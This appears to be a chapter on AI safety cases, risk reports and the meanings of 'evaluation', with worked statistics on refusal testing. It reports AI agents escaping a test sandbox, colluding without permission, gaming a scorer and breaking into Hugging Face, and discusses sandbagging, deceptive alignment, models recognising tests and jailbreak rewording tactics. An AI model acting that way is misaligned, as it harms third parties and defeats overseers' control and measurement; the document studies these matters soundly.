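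The rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" is harder to transfer than Feakins and colleagues suggest. They note that if an AI system has even a tiny chance of destroying humanity, the severity of the harm seems infinite, and they say the rule eases this problem. It does so only if somebody first puts a finite value on the harm. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and that another round of safety work would cut its probability from 0.02 to 0.01 percent. The expected benefit is:

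0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion

The owner should then spend at least $1 billion on the work, and could refuse to spend more only by showing that the higher cost was grossly disproportionate. If the harm were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate, and the owner could never release the system. In any case, no AI developer can justify a figure like 0.02 percent.

These difficulties excuse only some of what AI safety cases leave out. A company knows what data it used, which warnings its staff raised and who had the authority to stop a release, and it can record all this without any new science. Hilton's team implied that arguments about organisational culture matter mainly for less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues argue that a careful organisation matters even more when a system is powerful and nobody fully understands it. The Nimrod accident supports their view, because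 the failures between the people and companies responsible for the aircraft's safety case were as serious as the failure of the duct.

The York team's worked example begins with the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It considers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while concealing different goals. For each hazard, the diagram sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards, and cites published research as evidence. The example shows how a developer could organise such an argument, but not that any particular model is safe or that the cited methods are strong enough to support the top-level goal.

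### A trading zone without the goods

In 2024 a group of researchers who wanted more basic science in AI safety saw the gap between aspiration and practice as a reason for different fields to work together. They proposed the safety case as a boundary object around which a trading zone could form. Applied researchers would see it as a document to build from tests, basic researchers as a practical goal that showed which theoretical questions were worth answering, and policymakers as something a law could require.

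The proposal's main comparison is with nuclear power. American regulators expect the designers of a new reactor to show that its core would be seriously damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The designers can estimate this because they understand the physics, and official guides explain which calculations and assumptions are acceptable. The group conceded that AI has no comparable science, and that nobody can yet make a strong safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The most dangerous systems therefore lacked the safety cases that the group hoped people would use as a basis for exchange.

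In Galison's examples, the parties could test one another's work against something definite. Radar sets either worked or didn't, and the mathematicians and physicists could compare two numbers. A hypothetical safety case provides no such test. It is closer to what Star and Griesemer called an ideal type, a general description that fits no particular case. It can still be useful, because a theorist who asks what evidence would justify trusting a model may choose better problems. But researchers can agree on the goal for years without finding out that they expect different things from it.

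The proposed trading zone also left out safety engineers, who had been writing safety cases for decades. The group even credited Clymer and colleagues with introducing safety cases, although it also quoted the Ministry of Defence's definition.

Some people in each field have since begun to draw on the other's work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites Kelly's thesis and the ministry's standard alongside the papers by Clymer, Buhl and the UK institute. Feakins and colleagues take much of the evidence in their diagram from AI safety research. A trading zone in Galison's sense would also require people from both fields to build and review an actual case together.

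### From safety cases to risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted in 2025 that companies should write safety cases at all. He expected they would often be unable to show that their most advanced models were safe, but would keep developing them anyway. He thought a company that had to argue for safety in that position would be tempted to fool itself. Greenblatt preferred a risk report, in which a company collects the evidence on both sides, describes its failures and estimates how much danger remains.

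Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI versions and to paper safety. They are right about how engineers are supposed to use the method, but Leveson raised a similar worry about the established industries.

Anthropic began publishing risk reports that October. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. They concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier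 models for dangerous abilities, agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' abilities were still limited.

Later reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) questioned the strength of the reasoning in a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that a section on automated research, in which AI systems take over developing AI, did not adequately support its conclusion. Both times, Anthropic prepared changes and METR wrote a second review of them. This was the kind of exchange over an actual document that the 2024 proposal aimed for.

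Anthropic's 186-page August *Risk Report* (2026) looks very much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment has a "core argument" of eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, followed by a list of limitations. The company also had its model Claude review the assessment. The report meets part of the York objection, since it covers how Anthropic uses its models internally, and it covers several months instead of a single release. METR (2026) had found in June that regular assessments of a whole company were more promising than assessing each model when it came out.

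One group of claims shows the appeal and the difficulty of the safety case form. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to be present without Anthropic's knowledge. Each of its four sub-claims is weaker. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", one based on experience with earlier models and the other on the company's assessment of the new ones. The other two are that it is only "somewhat unlikely", one based on the company's experiments with deliberately harmful training and the other on its examination of how it trained these models.

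Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are fairly independent. Suppose that a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and that each of the four pieces of evidence is twice as likely if the model is sound. If the four are independent, they reduce the odds to:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16

That is a probability of about 6 percent. If all four depend on one mistaken assumption, they may count as only one piece of evidence, which leaves the probability at 33 percent. Anthropic may be relying on such an assumption, since it lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, both the new assessment and the experience with earlier models could look too reassuring.

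The August report also shows why such a document needs regular revision. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after finding a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

### What METR accepted and what it rejected

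In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

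In safety-case terms, METR accepted the claim but rejected much of the argument for it. The difference matters most for the next model, because good monitoring might still work on a more capable model, but a company that relies on its models' limitations has to make its argument again each time the models improve. An offshore regulator would have grounds to send back a safety case that did not show why a platform was safe, even if the regulator believed that it probably was.

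The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during this process.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive private data, and METR had the right to reveal whether any redactions affected its findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People can therefore quote METR accurately either to reassure or to raise the alarm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz combined both in a heading in *Anthropic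 Versus Anthropic* (2026), writing that METR "Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

A more important difference between a risk report and a traditional safety case is what happens when the argument fails.

| Document | When people write it | What they argue | Who outside has to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety case | From design until the platform closes | The operator controls the risks of this platform well enough | The regulator |
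| AI safety case, as Clymer and colleagues proposed it | Mainly before release, with monitoring afterwards | Releasing the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe | A regulator, if a law requires it |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | At intervals, for the whole company | The risk from its current models is low | Nobody |

The version of Anthropic's policy that introduced the new risk reports promises less than earlier versions did. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on that version, describes its design principle as flexibility and says the change broke promises people had relied on. Mowshowitz relays a similar criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who said the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company under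 competitive pressure may well need some flexibility, but the offshore regulations exist because a safety case has more force when its author cannot waive it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, questioned whether outsiders should focus on checking companies' arguments. She wrote that the science is too immature, and companies' claims too imprecise, for anyone to verify them cleanly. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses about the danger, look for evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could reach their own conclusions, and the public could judge whether the investigators were any good.

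This would help with confirmation bias, because the investigators would choose the questions and have less reason to want a reassuring answer. Somebody would still have to argue from the evidence that a model is safe enough to use, and the company that built the model knows most about it. METR could identify weak steps in Anthropic's reasoning partly because Anthropic had written the steps down and numbered them.

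## Evaluation: certificate, score or search for dangerous abilities

Much of the evidence in a company's risk report comes from evaluations, and "evaluation" is the loosest of the borrowed words. It can mean any organised test of an AI system whose result supports a claim about it, so red-team exercises, audits and benchmark runs can all be evaluations. But people tend to assume it means the kind of test their own field uses. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "capability evaluations", which developers and regulators use to mean tests of whether a system is safe to deploy, and businesses use to mean tests of whether a system can take over a task in their organisation.

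### Certificates for computers

In computer security, evaluating a product traditionally meant grading it. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book because of the color of its cover. Government evaluators examined each product and placed it in one of seven classes, from D, for products that met the requirements of no higher class, up to A1. A C2 system had to make each user log in individually and record what that person did. A B1 system also had to label data by secrecy and enforce the labels, even if a file's owner objected. For A1, the developer had to verify the design mathematically.

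Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating in 1995, but the evaluators had examined it without a network connection. The rating therefore did not cover computers that customers connected to an office network.

In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries merged their separate schemes into the Common Criteria. Under these rules, the developer writes a "security target", which lists the product's protective functions, the threats they should counter and the conditions of use. An approved laboratory checks the product against that document, and a government body issues the certificate. The original Common Criteria has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the functions work as described. At EAL4 it also studies the design and at least part of the source code, and EAL7 requires formal mathematical analysis.

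As with the proposed AI Assurance Levels, a higher Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) means only that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly. Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro warned that such a certificate was little help to anyone whose computer was on the internet.

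A security certificate covers only one version of a product, with particular settings, against the threats listed in its security target. If the owner installs an update, the certificate may no longer apply. But a buyer can find out who checked the product and what they checked.

### A score on unseen examples

Machine learning researchers evaluate a model by scoring it on held-out data, examples that they kept out of its training. A team with 10,000 photographs of skin, each with a doctor's diagnosis, might train a model on 8,000 of them and test it on the other 2,000, where memorised answers are no help.

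If the model gets 1,800 of the 2,000 right, its accuracy *p* is 90 percent. The standard error, which shows how much the figure would typically vary between test sets of size *n* from the same source, is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/2,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The team can be fairly confident that the true accuracy on similar photographs is between about 88.7 and 91.3 percent. The calculation doesn't cover a clinic with a different camera or different patients, and it doesn't determine whether 90 percent is good enough.

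### Whether a programme worked

Economists, criminologists and other social scientists evaluate public programmes to find out whether they achieved their aims. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began describing prison to visiting teenagers to frighten them away from crime. A documentary, *Scared Straight!*, made the visits famous, and other states copied them. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues later pooled the results of controlled trials and found that the visits made young people more likely to offend.

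The organisers could have shown that the visits took place and that the teenagers were frightened. An evaluator needs to know what would have happened otherwise, and the usual way to estimate this is to assign people at random to a group that takes part and a group that doesn't:

effect = average outcome with the programme − average outcome without it

A hospital could evaluate an AI assistant the same way, by giving it to half its doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. An assistant that scores 95 percent on medical questions might still have no effect because doctors ignore it, or do harm because they trust it when it is wrong.

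Few AI researchers study real-world impact. Burden and colleagues found only four such studies in a collection of more than 125 papers. One of the studies they discuss compared research ideas from language models with ideas from people, and reviewers judged the models' ideas more novel but less feasible. Trials with human participants are slow, expensive and subject to ethical rules, and a developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

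### Searching for danger

In AI safety, "evaluation", or "eval" for short, often means a search for dangerous abilities or tendencies. Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes set out this meaning in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They wanted developers to run two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations would show whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack or manipulate people, and alignment evaluations would show whether it was inclined to use such abilities for harm. The results would inform decisions about training, release and security.

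The early methods were informal. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes testers choosing an undesirable behaviour and trying to draw it out of the model with techniques such as red teaming. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can. It matters because a model may fail a task it is capable of if the request is badly worded or a tool is missing.

Testers now also have to watch for sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that sandbagging was unlikely. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about matters outsiders could not see, and the answers made METR more confident that the results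 were not misleading.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker needs many steps to reach a goal. OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's results as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain long and complex operations. A high score may mean that the developer needs stronger safeguards before releasing the model.

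### One sentence, four readings

"The model was evaluated before release" could be true in any of these fields. The sentence leaves out who evaluated the model and why, so readers make their own assumptions about both.

| Field | What a reader is likely to assume | What the reader could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security | An approved laboratory graded this version against published criteria | The certificate and the conditions of use |
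| Machine learning | Somebody measured how often the model succeeded on new examples | The score, the test set and the margin of error |
| Public policy | Somebody compared what happened with and without the model | Outcomes for both groups |
| AI safety | Testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities | The abilities they looked for and how hard they tried |

Burden and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act also uses "evaluation" in two senses: measuring capabilities to decide which general-purpose models fall under its rules on systemic risk, and identifying the risks of those models. These two tasks may require different tests.

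In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI says that before releasing a model it "conducts evaluations to assess the model's capabilities and inform the safeguards needed", which is very like the sentence in the table. Its example is ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, to estimate the most the model can do.

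A security evaluator would notice that OpenAI was testing the model without the classifiers included in its product. Under the Orange Book, a rating for that version would not have covered the product. The sentence also doesn't mention an outside laboratory or a grade that would stop a release.

A machine learning researcher would want the score. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had not been solved by any of the company's models before July. Together, the models had therefore solved at most 700, or 78 percent. Some of the 198 may be impossible, so the researcher would also want to know how many of the tasks can be solved.

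In the heading above the sentence, OpenAI says it conducts evaluations "to make its models safer". To a policy evaluator, this is a claim about cause and effect, which a capability score cannot support. OpenAI would have to show that evaluations changed its safeguards and that those changes prevented harm.

OpenAI evidently used the language of AI safety, where it makes sense to remove a model's safeguards and see what it can do. Other testers would understand this at once, but a customer who has bought certified software may well assume that somebody has graded and passed the model.

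### Proposals for one discipline

In 2025 three groups of researchers proposed ways to bring these traditions closer together. The most ambitious proposal was *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, by Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and Hugging Face. They argue that benchmarks, red teaming and one-off audits do not amount to a science. A science has testable theories and instruments that give consistent results, and it improves both over time, whereas AI researchers release benchmarks that they expect to be obsolete within months.

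The proposal draws on the history of other products. Car makers and officials first blamed accidents on drivers, and responded with driving lessons and laws against drunk driving. When deaths kept rising, attention moved to "crashworthiness", or how well a car protects people in a collision. European rules later expanded this protection to include pedestrians and cyclists. Drug regulators test before approval and also collect reports of harm afterwards. Such reports helped reveal that some COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, mostly in young males, and officials adjusted their advice.

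Weidinger and colleagues want results from the actual use of AI systems to improve the tests run before release. If monitoring showed that code written by an AI system worked but that users kept misunderstanding it, developers could start testing whether people can understand the code. As of December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

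Machine learning researchers would have to stop relying on cheap, fixed tests as their main evidence about products. The paper reports that running one broad set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took about 20,000 hours on specialised chips, whereas researchers could run the older tests on a laptop in a few hours. Safety testers would have to give up some of their freedom to improvise, because researchers cannot build on results they cannot repeat or compare. Developers would have to accept that testing continues after release.

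The paper is less convincing about institutions. It says the US Food and Drug Administration, which it dates to a 1938 law, made possible Harvey Wiley's "Poison Squad" experiments, in which volunteers ate food containing suspect chemicals. But Wiley, a government chemist, began those experiments in 1902, four years before Congress passed the first general food and drug law. The tests helped create the institution, so AI evaluators can do useful work before there is a strong regulator.

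Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, start from definitions. They argue that testing generative AI is like measuring democracy or ideology, because the important concepts are abstract and people disagree about them. They borrow a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that has four levels:

- The background concept is everything that people might mean by a word.
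- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that somebody can observe.
- The measurement instruments are the procedures for observing them, such as instructions for human raters or an automatic classifier.
- The measurements are the results.

Suppose a team wants to measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups. It first chooses the groups and defines "demeaning". Research in linguistics and psychology might lead it to look for patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The team then decides how to combine the patterns into a score, perhaps by counting every occurrence, so that an answer with two animal comparisons and one disease comparison would score 3. It hires raters and writes their instructions only after making these choices.

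Somebody may object that a disease comparison is worse than an animal comparison and should count for more. People with disabilities may point out that the list leaves out the habit of calling them "inspirational". They can raise these objections without knowing how to program, because the definition is written before the code. Wallach and colleagues say that machine learning researchers often skip writing a definition and go straight from a vague concept to a dataset. In two well-known tests of stereotyping, crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

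Under this proposal, machine learning researchers would give up their near-monopoly on deciding what a test is about. It would be harder on safety testers, who often find dangers nobody has defined. A team that had to list every form of "deception" before it started might miss a new one. The framework allows people to revise their definitions, so one solution is to let red teams explore freely and to define a concept only when somebody wants to measure how common it is.

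The framework also takes a lot of work, as Wallach and colleagues admit. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas, 2024) had already argued that evaluators should define the context of use and the metric as carefully as the concept. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026), members of the same Microsoft group built AI tools to help write the definitions. That could save time, but it would also let AI systems help decide what counts as "fairness" or "reasoning" in tests of AI systems.

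Burden and colleagues sorted the papers they surveyed into six paradigms, or styles of evaluation. They found that 57 percent belonged to benchmarking and 10 percent to the search for dangerous abilities. About 8 percent belonged to verification, which tries to guarantee a system's behaviour within stated limits and is the closest of the six to security certification. Researchers in two other paradigms used methods from psychology to infer a model's underlying abilities or to test hypotheses about its behaviour. Studies of real-world impact made up 3 percent. Burden and colleagues chose papers for variety, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to the field.

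They would like researchers to combine these styles without merging them, and to learn what other groups have already worked out. Each group would have to give up only the belief that its own method is what "evaluation" means. This proposal is close to Galison's trading zone and is the easiest of the three to adopt, but it gives a regulator no way to choose when two styles of evaluation lead to different conclusions about the same model.

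### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an evaluation caused the kind of harm that evaluators try to prevent. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. The models worked as agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

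OpenAI first described this as a "security incident during model evaluation" and "an unprecedented cyber incident". In August its technical report described the event as part of "routine testing", while a blog post published the same day called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Both descriptions can be true, since a routine test can have an extraordinary result. OpenAI used the "warning shot" description to argue that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", and that other developers' models will soon be able to do the same.

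METR counted the event among "misalignment incidents" and investigated why the agents behaved this way. Its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had first said that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence.

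METR did not examine whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack. Its agreement with the company left out the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and OpenAI's plans for repair. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and warned that the agents were often unreliable. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

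California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Journalists had written that the models "went rogue", as in Fatimah's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The complaint dismisses such talk as science fiction and holds the people who decided to run the test responsible. It adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

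"Warning shot" is harder to reconcile with "foreseeable harm" than with "routine testing". People learn something new from a warning, but California alleges that OpenAI already knew enough to foresee the harm. OpenAI's own account gives this allegation some support. On 27 June, staff traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says the leaders handling a later alert did not understand how significant the agents' communication was, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. This suggests that OpenAI could have stopped the tests sooner, but it doesn't show that anyone there could have predicted an attack on another company by hundreds of agents.

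The two sides also disagree about who noticed first. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. But OpenAI's report says the company's own monitoring detected suspicious activity on 19 July and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July, without OpenAI's help.

According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The Decoder also reports METR's statement that Anthropic has had similar incidents, in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat. OpenAI's complaint about selective enforcement may be fair, but it weakens any argument that nobody could have seen the danger.

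The evaluation failed as a measurement because the agents were trying to cheat. METR understood that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted a correct answer no matter how an agent got it, although the benchmark's published rules also required the agent to exploit the intended weakness. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the instrument did not match the definition. As a search for dangerous abilities, the evaluation found more than its designers had planned. OpenAI said the incident implied that the abilities its models had shown on simulated networks also work on real ones.

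A policy evaluator would count the damage to Hugging Face among the costs of OpenAI's testing programme, and California's case rests on much the same reasoning. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay penalties. The judge may then have to decide how secure a test of a dangerous model must be, without a standard like the Orange Book to apply.

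## What a test result can establish

People who agree on what an evaluation is can still disagree about what its result proves. Someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has shown that a failure exists. Sending the chatbot 1,000 such requests and getting 20 dangerous answers gives an estimate of how often it fails. A manager who approves the chatbot for release based on either result is treating that result as an assurance, meaning a reason to believe that failures will not matter in use.

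These readings need different amounts of evidence. One example proves that a failure exists, however strange the request that produced it. An estimate needs many trials and a description of how the testers chose them. An assurance also requires knowing what people will ask the system, who will try to break it and how much harm a failure would do, and little of that comes from the test. Weidinger and colleagues write that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits cannot give assurances about how an AI system will perform in different domains or for different groups of users.

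Security practitioners usually want a test to produce an example of a failure, machine learning researchers want an estimate of the failure rate, and regulators and safety engineers want assurance that the system is safe. They are most likely to misunderstand one another when a test finds no failures, because there is no example to examine and an estimated failure rate of zero is easy to mistake for assurance.

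### Three hundred refusals

Suppose that a team sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If every request has the same chance *p* of getting a dangerous answer, and no request affects another, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1 percent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A model that failed so often would seldom get through the test without a single failure, so the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent. (A good approximation for this limit is 3/*n*.)

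Even if the failure rate is at most 1 percent, an attacker who can try thousands of times may still succeed. The table compares what the testers would see with what an attacker could achieve in 5,000 attempts, for several true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trials find nothing | Chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.3% |
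| 0.01% | 97% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 5% |

At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the testers will probably report a perfect score even if they make no mistakes, and the attacker will almost certainly succeed. To lower their upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1 percent, the testers would need about 3,000 refusals in a row, or about 300,000 for 0.001 percent.

Aircraft engineers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Regulators often require a critical part to run for an average of a billion hours between failures. In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist Downer (2017) cites a calculation that demonstrating this would take more than 114,000 years of testing without a failure. Engineers therefore test parts to a lower standard and install two. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million, provided that the failures are independent.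 AI developers use the same idea when they put a classifier behind a model that already refuses dangerous requests. But if one disguised request can get past both, the second safeguard adds much less protection than multiplying their failure rates would imply.

### What an attacker changes

The calculation for the 300 refusals assumes that attempts are independent and that the test requests resemble those users will send, but an attacker tries to make both assumptions false.

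Suppose that dangerous requests come in 1,000 equally common types, and that the model always answers one type and always refuses the others. The average failure rate is 0.1 percent, and a team that tests 300 requests at random has a 74 percent chance of finding no failures. An attacker who repeats one refused request 5,000 times will be refused every time, so the 99.3 percent in the table can be too high. But an attacker who studies the refusals and changes the wording might find the bad type after 50 attempts. From then on, every request of that type will work for the attacker and for anyone who reads about it online, so the average failure rate the team was trying to measure won't predict how often they succeed.

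Defenders can interfere with the attempts too. If a company bans an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker needs 250 accounts to make 5,000 attempts.

On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra, released in the autumn of 2026, refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement if the two models faced the same requests. The refusal rate is useful for comparing the models, but nobody can convert it into the chance of a successful attack on the product. Treating the other 8.5 percent as an attacker's chance of success on each independent attempt would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. But real attackers choose their own requests, and OpenAI also monitors use and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

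### The judgement under every test

Sociologists of technology have long been interested in how test results carry over to actual use. Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that tests are to technology what experiments are to science. Engineers use a machine's behavior in a test to infer how it will behave in service, which makes sense only if they judge the two situations to be alike in the ways that matter. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. A more realistic test can reduce the problem but not remove it, because someone still has to judge whether the test is realistic enough.

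Jet engines are a good example because their tests look simple. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an engine, engineers run it at full climbing power and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) lists the required birds: one weighing four pounds (eight pounds for very large engines), a volley of eight weighing a pound and a half each, and a volley of sixteen small ones. An engine fails if, for example, it catches fire or throws pieces of blade through its casing.

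Critics dispute what the bird-strike test implies about flying, though few people dispute what happens on the test stand. The cannon fires the birds at 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at takeoff and landing. Critics would prefer 250 knots, the usual speed limit at low altitude. The FAA replies that faster birds would put less stress on the most vulnerable part of the blade. The Air Line Pilots Association calls this an unproven assumption. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, adds that engineers first have to decide which part is the most vulnerable, and that the answer can change with the bird's speed and weight. The critics also doubt that sixteen birds fired one after another resemble a flock, since one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas.

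Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist who followed the VIPER dispute, had earlier found similar doubts about nuclear missiles. The US Air Force measured their accuracy by firing them from California at a target area in the Marshall Islands. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, and critics questioned whether results from one route applied to the other. The engineers who ran the tests also had private doubts, because they knew how many assumptions the published accuracy figures depended on. MacKenzie later described a "certainty trough", in which doubt was high among the people who produced the measurements and among outsiders hostile to the programme, and lowest among the managers and officials who relied on the figures. In AI testing, people who read the summary of a system card would be in the same position as those managers and officials.

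The audience for a test can also affect how hard it is. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) examines American attempts to hit a dummy warhead in space with an interceptor. The defenders typically knew the target, the decoys, and the time and direction of the attack. The dummy carried a GPS unit or a radar beacon because no suitable radar could track the early part of its flight. One of the three attempts under President Clinton hit the target. Supporters took such hits as evidence that the approach worked, while critics asked what would happen against an enemy who used better decoys and gave no warning. Later, after several public failures, officials moved to easier tests, which taught the engineers less. An AI company that publishes its own test results has a similar reason to prefer tests it expects to pass.

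People accept most test results as fact. Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, quote MacKenzie's argument that "logic" and "reality" cannot fully explain this. He argues that it also depends on accredited practitioners sharing conventions about what counts as adequate testing, and on other people trusting those practitioners. Marres and Stark object that so many people now doubt experts that sociologists can no longer assume this trust. In AI testing, practitioners also come from several fields with different conventions. A machine learning researcher may accept a held-out dataset as a fair sample of use, while a security practitioner considers any test unrealistic if the attacker cannot change tactics.

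### Twelve wins on one network

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest cyber range without human help. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike an easier range the institute used in April, it has no route planted for the attacker to find.

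*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design. Each model began with a connection to the network but no login details. The institute gave it only one goal, which was to take control of the research department's Windows computers by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password.

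GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, but it was slower and had a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

A single success would have proved that a model can break into this network. All 12 runs succeeded, which also allows an estimate of the success rate. If the true rate were 78 percent, 12 successes in a row would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on Zero Energy is very probably higher than that. But because all 12 attempts were on one network, they provide almost no evidence about what share of real companies' networks the model could enter.

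The institute stated its conditions in detail:

- It disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system was responding to signs of an intruder.
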